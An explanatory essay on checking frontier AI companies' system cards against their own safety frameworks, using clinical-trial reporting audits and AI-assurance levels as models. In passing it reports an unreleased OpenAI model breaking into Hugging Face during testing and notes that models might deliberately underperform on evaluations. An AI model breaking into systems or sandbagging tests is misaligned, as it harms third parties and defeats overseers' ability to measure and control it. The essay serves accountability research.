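# Auditing system cards against frontier AI safety frameworks

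## Safety frameworks, system cards and the gap between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of document about the severe risks those models may pose. A safety framework is a standing policy that describes which dangerous abilities the company will test for, how it will limit the risk and what it will disclose. A system card is released with a particular model and reports the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. Because the framework comes first, an outsider can compare the two and look for promises in the framework that have no match in the card.

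METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more have joined them since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. Most of this activity is still voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

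### What a framework contains

METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, nine set capability thresholds, and only seven say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

Anthropic and Google each have one main framework. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, and Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own risk policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies parts of that policy to new legal duties. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the *Preparedness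 Framework* after concluding that its coming Astra model might have reached the highest cyber threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Governance Framework) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
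| Thresholds | Four described levels of capability or use | Three tiers per area, none yet for manipulation | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Testing | Evaluations of every model that a Risk Report covers | Evaluations before deployment | Assessment before a new model's first external deployment, with an exception for low-risk releases |
| Rule for acting | Delay in certain competitive situations; otherwise a reasoned case that benefits justify the risks | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | No external deployment of a model past a threshold until a governance body accepts the remaining risk |
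| Public reporting | A Risk Report every three to six months | Details in a system card or other reporting at launch | No promise to publish results for each model |

A capability threshold describes in words something a model might be able to do, and the wording is loose. For biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools they had in 2021. Google asks whether it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". None of the three companies names a test score at which a model reaches its threshold.

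The companies use judgement, in stages, to turn test scores into a verdict. Google starts with early warning evaluations and sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level. Reaching it triggers a closer analysis and a response plan. If Google concludes that the model has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that safeguards have brought the risk down to an acceptable level, and a governance body decides whether to release the model. OpenAI also starts with easily run tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has reached one. To establish that, it uses expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and outside evaluations, then makes a "holistic judgment". Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests, and now writes that it cannot say in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will settle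 the matter.

The two main kinds of safeguards are security measures, which keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and deployment measures, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

The last row of the table, on reporting, omits some awkward details. Anthropic's most specific promises concern the Risk Report, which covers all its public models at once and does not come out with each release. The report should include the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic may redact material, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must disclose that each redaction exists. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Google's section on disclosure is much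 less detailed. The company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and says it may consider telling other organisations.

### What a system card contains

The system card developed from the "model card", a short standard fact sheet that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. System cards can now run to hundreds of pages. Typically the company describes the model, reports test results for each of the framework's risk areas, states whether the model has crossed a threshold, and describes its safeguards and any outside testing.

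In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) states that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It also describes OpenAI's response, which included stricter isolation of the model inside the company. In the weeks after launch, OpenAI added to the card results from updated alignment evaluations and an appendix on a new agent product, and logged both changes by date. Because a card can change after publication, an auditor needs to record which version they read.

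Developers use different names for these documents. Google publishes model cards and, for some models, a separate framework report. In the introduction to its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic distinguished that report from the system cards it issues with each model, which analyse some dimensions of risk. Here, "system card" means any of these documents that accompanies a release.

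### Promises to test, to report and to act

A commitment is a statement in a framework that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Google commits to evaluate when it says it will assess a model before first external deployment. OpenAI commits to report when it says it will publish details of its assessments at launch, and it commits to act on a result when it says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A single sentence can contain more than one kind of commitment. Anthropic's promise to document evaluations and their results for each model requires it to run the evaluations and report the results.

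A system card is much better evidence about some safety framework promises than about others. Readers can usually check a promise to report in the card itself, because the results are either there or missing. For a promise to evaluate, the card contains only the company's statement that it ran the test. Readers can check only part of a promise to act. They can see that OpenAI released a model, but whether it kept its promise depends on whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and OpenAI judges that itself.

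Some relevant promises appear outside the frameworks. Before the Astra launch, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would share more details of its safety, security and alignment testing in the system card. An auditor who works only from the Preparedness Framework would miss this promise.

### Three gaps

An audit that also covers a company's conduct compares what the company said it would do, what it says it did, and what it did.

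Safety frameworks and system cards are both public, so a reader can compare them without the company's help. If a company's framework commits it to testing for some ability and its system card reports no such test, the reader can see the mismatch.

The gap between framework and conduct is harder to see from outside. Anthropic (2026) offers a rare look at it in a self-review on its page of policy updates. In October 2024 the company listed four places where it had fallen short of the letter of its own policy. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and the tests in one area could not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic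 judged that all four posed minimal risk, and its revised policy extended the three-month interval to six months. These lapses are small, but the company had recorded the weak elicitation in an internal report, which outside readers can't see.

In a more serious example from 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. The incident may or may not have broken a commitment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but system cards come with releases, so there was no card for this model to check.

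The third gap is between the system card and the company's conduct. A company might report a test as more thorough than it was, or describe a safeguard that it had switched off for some customers. The card could then match the framework and still be misleading. A company might also run every test it promised but leave one out of the card, in which case the card would not match the framework even though the company's conduct did.

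An audit of documents directly measures only the gap between the framework and the system card. It can raise suspicions about the company's conduct, and the company may answer them by producing the missing result, but the auditor can only infer what happened inside the company.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the Act's requirement that these developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

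The statute also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact material, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

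SB 53 is relevant to all three gaps. A developer that does not follow its framework violates the law's duty to comply with it, even if its system card is faultless. A developer that misdescribes its conduct in a system card risks violating the law's ban on misleading statements.

OpenAI has named its Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic states in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Someone who checks a Claude system card against the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore checking whether Anthropic kept a voluntary promise, and a mismatch is not by itself evidence that it breached the statute's duty to comply.

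Companies can choose to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties in the EU's AI Act for models that pose systemic risk. Signatories write a safety and security framework, and Measure 4.1 of the Code requires them to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only so far as these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI describes its Governance Framework as the public summary of its framework under the Code, so an outside auditor is working from that summary rather than the full framework.

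*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) names New York and Illinois as states that have followed SB 53, which it describes as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify the claims. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), though the audits don't start until 2028.

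### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical researchers have compared trial plans with trial reports for decades. Before a clinical trial begins, its investigators write a protocol that sets out which patients they will enrol, which treatments they will compare, which outcome matters most and how they will analyse it. They also enter the protocol's main points in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps a dated record. When they write up the results, they are supposed to follow a reporting guideline, which lists what the report must contain. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomised trials, those that assign patients to treatments by chance. It first appeared in 1996, and the 2025 revision has 30 items, including how the investigators randomised patients and whether they changed any outcomes after the trial began.

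This lets an auditor of trials check an article against CONSORT for completeness, and separately against the protocol or registry entry for changes to the main outcome. Even a complete article may report a different main outcome from the one the investigators had announced.

A safety framework resembles a trial protocol in that the company says beforehand what it will test and what it will do about the results. It also resembles a reporting guideline where the company says what it will publish. These similarities are why methods from research on trial reporting apply to system cards.

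The parallel with clinical trials is imperfect because AI companies have more control over their own standards. Investigators write their own protocols, but an ethics committee normally reviews them, and investigators can't write their own version of CONSORT. An AI company writes its own framework and can revise it. Anthropic had five successive versions of its policy in force between February and July 2026, with its board approving changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body. SB 53 narrows the difference somewhat by listing topics that a framework must address, but the company still decides what to promise on each.

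A company's adherence rate, the share of applicable checks that its system card satisfies, depends partly on how much its framework promises. Releasing a model without publishing any test results for it would break one promise in the disclosure section of OpenAI's framework, but none in the same section of Google's. Because a company can raise its rate by promising less, the rate needs to be reported alongside a separate judgement of how demanding the framework is.

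## The case for checking published documents item by item

An adherence rate depends partly on how much a company promised, but anyone can work it out, which isn't true of most measures of AI companies. A student with a spare week could list what OpenAI said it would publish, read the system card for a new model and mark each promise as kept or broken, without knowing anyone at OpenAI or signing a confidentiality agreement.

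Checking item by item also holds a lab to a standard it wrote itself. A lab can answer a poor grade from an outside group by saying the group used the wrong criteria, but that is harder to say when the criteria are the lab's own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes a promise by OpenAI that its published information will cover the scope of its testing, evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. If a system card has no evaluation for one tracked category, OpenAI might answer that the result is in another document, that the promise didn't apply to this release, or that it has since changed the promise. A reader can check most of these factual claims.

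In a careful audit, the coder (the person or language model applying the rules) also records the passage that justifies the mark for each item, or notes that there wasn't one. Someone who disagrees can then argue about a single item and the passage cited for it.

There is also a political argument for outside checks. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice give frameworks legal weight but leave companies to decide what goes in them and to verify them. If so, without outside readers the companies would be left to check themselves, at least until Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

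Checking a system card item by item can be useful even if the card doesn't prove that a model is safe. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) offers templates for auditing release documents. Samadi accepts that these documents don't verify safety by themselves, but sees value in them because they make particular claims open to inspection.

### How a CONSORT study works

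The best evidence that item-by-item checking is practical comes from medicine, where researchers have checked thousands of clinical trials this way. *A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Zambonin Mazzoleni, Bergna and colleagues, 2024) uses an easy-to-follow method to study trials of osteopathy, a manual therapy.

The reviewers first registered their own protocol. They then searched four medical databases for randomised trials of osteopathic treatment published between 2011 and 2023, assessed 196 records and kept 131. Because they included every trial that met their criteria, they couldn't pick out the ones that would look bad.

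Their checklist was the 2010 version of CONSORT, which has 25 numbered items, some in two parts. Two reviewers coded the articles after six hours of training to read the items the same way, and a third settled conflicts. The reviewers scored an item 1 if the article described it well and 0 if the information was missing, and used a separate code for items that didn't apply.

If 30 items apply to a trial and the article describes 18, its adherence rate is 60%. The same codes also give the rate at which articles describe each item when it applies.

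The osteopathic trials averaged 57% on the checklist, ranging from 18% to 97%. The rates for separate parts of the checklist are more informative than the average, because they show that the gaps were mostly in the material a sceptical reader would want. Almost every article covered its introduction properly (99%), but the methods and results sections each reached only 51%. Only 21% of trials discussed how far their findings would apply to other patients, and 4% gave the location of the full protocol.

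Leading journals had similar gaps. Stevanovic, Schmitz and colleagues (2015), in *CONSORT Item Reporting Quality in the Top Ten Ranked Journals*, checked all 119 randomised trials that the ten top-ranked critical care journals published in 2011, fifteen years after CONSORT was introduced. The median trial reported 61.1% of the items, with a range of 33.3% to 86.5%. Every article explained its scientific background, but only 37.0% described allocation concealment, the steps that keep staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without concealment, a doctor could steer sicker patients into one group and bias the comparison.

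Some fields do much better. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (Ivković, Bruchfeld and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 trials in an immune disease that often affects the kidneys and respiratory tract. With no credit for partial reporting, the median trial reported 83% of the items that applied to it, and the worst reported 61%. Of the 31 trials, 71% described allocation concealment, but only 3% reported whether the investigators had changed the trial's outcomes after it began.

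These samples are small, and each comes from a single field. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) covers far more. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 21,041 trial articles published between 1966 and 2024, one checklist item at a time. Average adherence rose from 27% in the articles from 1966 to 1990 to 57% in those from 2010 to 2024. CONSORT didn't exist in the earlier period, so the 27% doesn't show that researchers ignored it. Human reviewers checked the model's judgements on 70 articles and found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

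The *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* describes a review by Samaan and colleagues of 50 systematic reviews of adherence, covering many clinical areas and study designs. Only some of the 50 reported acceptable overall levels of completeness.

| | Trials | Overall adherence | Discuss how far findings generalise | Say where to find the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
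| Osteopathy (Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues) | 131 | 57% (mean) | 21% | 4% |
| Critical care (Stevanovic and colleagues) | 119 | 61% (median) | 76% | 3% |
| Vasculitis (Ivković and colleagues) | 31 | 83% (median) | 94% | 90% |
| All fields (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 21,041 | 57% (2010–2024) | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The column on generalising is a reason to be cautious about comparing these studies. Its figures imply that vasculitis researchers are almost sixty times as likely as trialists in general to discuss whether their findings apply elsewhere, which is hard to believe. Much of the variation probably comes from how strictly each team interpreted the item.

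Audit results also depend on how inapplicable items are scored. Stevanovic and colleagues allowed "not applicable" for only one item, so a trial that reported no changes to its outcomes because it had made none counted as a failure. Their reporting rate for outcome changes was 0.8%. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues judged the same item inapplicable in most of their trials. Srinivasan and colleagues dropped four items because their language model repeatedly mistook events that hadn't happened for events that authors hadn't reported. An auditor of system cards will run into the same problem, because many promises in a safety framework apply only if a model reaches some threshold.

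It is harder to establish whether complete reporting reflects the quality of the work. In osteopathy, trials with a low risk of bias from randomisation scored about 25 percentage points higher on CONSORT than those with a high risk. This is limited support for document checks, because the reviewers judged the risk of bias from the same articles. An article that leaves out how the investigators randomised patients will tend to do badly on both measures, however careful the trial was. Stevanovic and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues both say that they measured whether information was present, not how good it was.

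Still, the method finds real omissions and works on a very large scale. It also identifies specific problems for journal editors, who can do little with a figure like "61%" but can ask authors to describe allocation concealment.

### The White House commitments

The closest large study of AI companies concerns promises they made to the US government. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments announced by the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, securing model weights, watermarking, public reporting and research on societal risks.

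Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments' text. For example, they drew four indicators from a sentence that commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", among other things. They then wrote criteria for each indicator. A company earned the point on safety teams if it identified such a team and its documentation indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

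The team scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores. It used only material that the companies had released themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got a 1 if this material showed that it had met the indicator, and a 0 otherwise. Two authors each assigned all 480 scores independently, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled the disagreements, which affected about a quarter of the scores.

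OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

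Wang and colleagues report the overall average as 52% in the abstract on the journal's website, 54% in the abstract of the conference paper and 53% in the abstract of the full version. The body of the paper gives 53.3%, which matches the table of individual scores, where the total is 256 out of 480 points.

The lowest average, for the security of model weights, also has two figures, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The difference comes from one company, the data analytics firm Palantir. In the table of scores, Palantir has all three weight security points, but in the text it is one of eleven companies with none, and no company has full marks. Without Palantir's three points, the average is 16.7%, so the 17% figure fits the text and the mistake appears to be in Palantir's row of the table.

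This discrepancy is inconvenient, but it also shows a strength of the method. Because Wang and colleagues published every score, an outsider can find the inconsistency, trace it to one company and work out how much it matters.

The 17% is harder to interpret because the companies had promised to protect their weights, but most had never promised to tell the public how. Some have a sensible reason to say little, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief. A score of zero means only that the team found no adequate public evidence.

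Public reporting is different, because a company that doesn't disclose has failed to meet that commitment. The average score on it was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. This is the study's most telling result for system cards, though it describes companies at the end of 2024, and many of the 16 weren't building frontier models.

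The highest average, 92.2% for watermarking and related tools, is partly an artefact. Half the companies met these indicators without doing anything because they made no audio or image models. CONSORT coders would normally call such items inapplicable. Excluding all four watermarking indicators for those eight companies lowers the overall rate from 53.3% to 50.0%. The difference is small, but it comes from the coding rule rather than the companies' behaviour.

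Vague promises were harder to score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues rewarded constructive steps and disregarded contradictory ones, partly to keep the scoring consistent. They question whether commitments this broad mean much. A supporter of document checks can accept that and still say the exercise was useful, because trying to score a promise showed how little it required.

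### Three model reports against STREAM

Wang and colleagues scored companies based on whatever the companies had published, whereas Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the system cards in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They used STREAM, a reporting standard that all three had helped write and that explicitly cites CONSORT as a precedent.

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) for chemical and biological risk. Its criteria cover reporting of, for instance, how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, how human experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to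 one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test.

Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports for three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was at the time.

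For each benchmark in each report, the coders rated every applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit required all the elements STREAM lists as the minimum, and full credit also required all or most of the additional ones. If a company withheld a detail on security grounds, the coders could still count it as met if an outside party had vouched for it. Two analysts worked independently on most of the evaluations, but only one did the first pass on Gemini. All three authors then discussed every judgement and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

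The company review is worth copying because it lets the company point out passages the coders missed, while the coders still make the final decision.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were not met by any. Taken together, the best practices across the reports therefore fully met 35% of the criteria and at least partly met 70%. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark but 8 of 22 for another test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

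None of the documents included sample questions, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

Some of these gaps change what a reader would believe. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so a reader would see steady progress over the last model. But when Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

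In a subtler case from the o3 report, OpenAI tested o3 on virology problems in a format with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its harder recommended format, in which the model must pick out all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this was hardly concealment. But someone reading the card alone could easily conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

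STREAM came out after all three reports, so developers that missed a criterion did not break a promise. Reed and colleagues concede that reasonable people could code some items differently. They called for similar comparisons of later models, but no one seems to have published a newer application of STREAM. The 2025 figures are weak evidence about the cards of late 2026, particularly because Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

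### An outside template or the company's own promises

STREAM and CONSORT are templates in which someone other than the company decides what a good report contains. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) took this approach much further. Its template draws on the EU's AI Act and an academic transparency index, and has eight weighted sections. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total and critical risks for 20%. Software searches public sources for evidence on each topic, and three language models label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent by majority vote.

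Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in all. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Providers lost the most points on deception, hallucinations and child safety.

At that price anyone can score every new release, and the results are comparable because every model is scored on the same questions. But the ranking depends heavily on the template. In July 2026 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, one of the leaders in the *Atlas*, received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades companies on safety. Both results could be right, because the *Atlas* measures documentation while the index measures safety more broadly, and the two cover different periods.

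An outside template also can't establish that a company broke its commitments. The *Atlas* deducts points for missing sycophancy results even if the developer never promised to test for sycophancy, though the omission may be a good reason to want a better framework.

Checking a card against the company's own promises can supply that evidence, but it can't detect whether those promises set a low standard. Axios reported that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. An index with its own standard can mark companies down for this, but an audit against their current frameworks would miss it. Future of Life Institute reviewers also criticised the frameworks directly, writing that they "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or properly independent audits.

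All 16 companies in the White House study had signed essentially the same commitments, so Wang and colleagues could check each company against its own promises and also compare the companies with one another. Safety frameworks differ too much from company to company to allow that comparison.

No published study seems to have systematically coded system cards against the companies' own safety frameworks, though several come close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, but it rates what the companies promise. OpenAI's framework, for example, gets 90% for providing a board committee that oversees risk decisions, based on what OpenAI wrote about the committee. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines four companies' system cards and related reports alongside their frameworks, mostly through close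 reading rather than counting, to see whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim and then to the remaining risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged particular breaches, but these allegations don't show how often companies comply.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* is the closest in method. It takes the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave and breaks them into testable statements, 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI. It then tests whether models comply in adversarial conversations and compares the results with the company's system card. This is a systematic audit of models' behaviour against a company's own words, whereas an audit of safety frameworks would test whether the company did and reported what it promised.

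## The case for inspecting companies from inside

A company decides which tests to describe in its system card, how much detail to give, and whether to mention test runs that went badly. People who want outsiders to inspect AI companies from inside therefore think that checking documents can't show whether a company applied its framework.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. It proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify a company's safety claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest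 in more auditing.

Public documents are expected to become less informative. Companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and they already withhold some details about weapons risks that could help an attacker. More capable models might also deliberately do badly on tests, which would be hard to spot from a table of scores.

A system card also covers only one release, while a company runs many models and versions at once. A card can describe the main product accurately but omit a version with weaker safeguards that the company built for one customer. It can also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

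Much of the argument rests on comparisons with other industries. Financial auditors read confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can use without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues take the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. But they also cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI auditors would have only a handful of potential clients, so they could easily end up in the same position.

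### How many published claims can a reader verify?

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On its three-point scale, only 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

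These figures are weak evidence about frontier system cards, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face with a few lines of description, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer documents. A poorly supported claim may also be true. Still, it's discouraging that safety claims were the hardest to verify, since auditors care about them most.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject, because its sample includes system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only seven of the 20 reports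 gave any information about access, and only three about integrity.

Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and all seven scored zero on integrity, which is awkward for supporters of inspection. Staufer and colleagues judged only the reporting, so the evaluators may have been independent, but readers couldn't tell from the reports.

### Four levels of access

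Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and its system card reports a test that found little risk. A reader can see that the company reported a result. What an inspector could add depends on their access, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an audit lasts a few weeks to a few months. Auditors can query several versions of the model, switch off its safety classifiers and run private tests. This lets them check the company's biological weapons score by testing the model for the same ability themselves. They see some confidential documents and interview a few key staff, but they accept most of what the company says about its own conduct.

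AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, examines samples of its training and testing logs, reads its release checklists and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor could find out whether the biological weapons test took place before release, and whether the company ran several tests and reported the most flattering one. The auditor also checks that the model examined is the one customers are using.

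An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years, and the auditors may examine any system or decision. They can inspect the models' weights and training data, and they track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They would therefore learn about models that have no system card.

At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Several independent teams make unannounced visits, check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need audits this strict.

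| | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | Gaps between paperwork and practice |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
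| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most to someone checking a framework, because AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor starts to see whether the company did what its documents say.

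### Models that never get a system card

A company's framework can apply to a model that the company uses only internally, even though that model may never have a system card. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans".

The Hugging Face break-in led to a dispute over whether the OpenAI models involved had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought they had. Under its framework, OpenAI would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading of the framework. But he acknowledged that the wording left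 room for argument, because the threshold refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones these models had used might not qualify.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later described the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI evidently hadn't rated this prototype Critical, since it later called Astra its first model to reach that level, but outsiders have no system card to check for its reasons.

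The law may not help much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this model.

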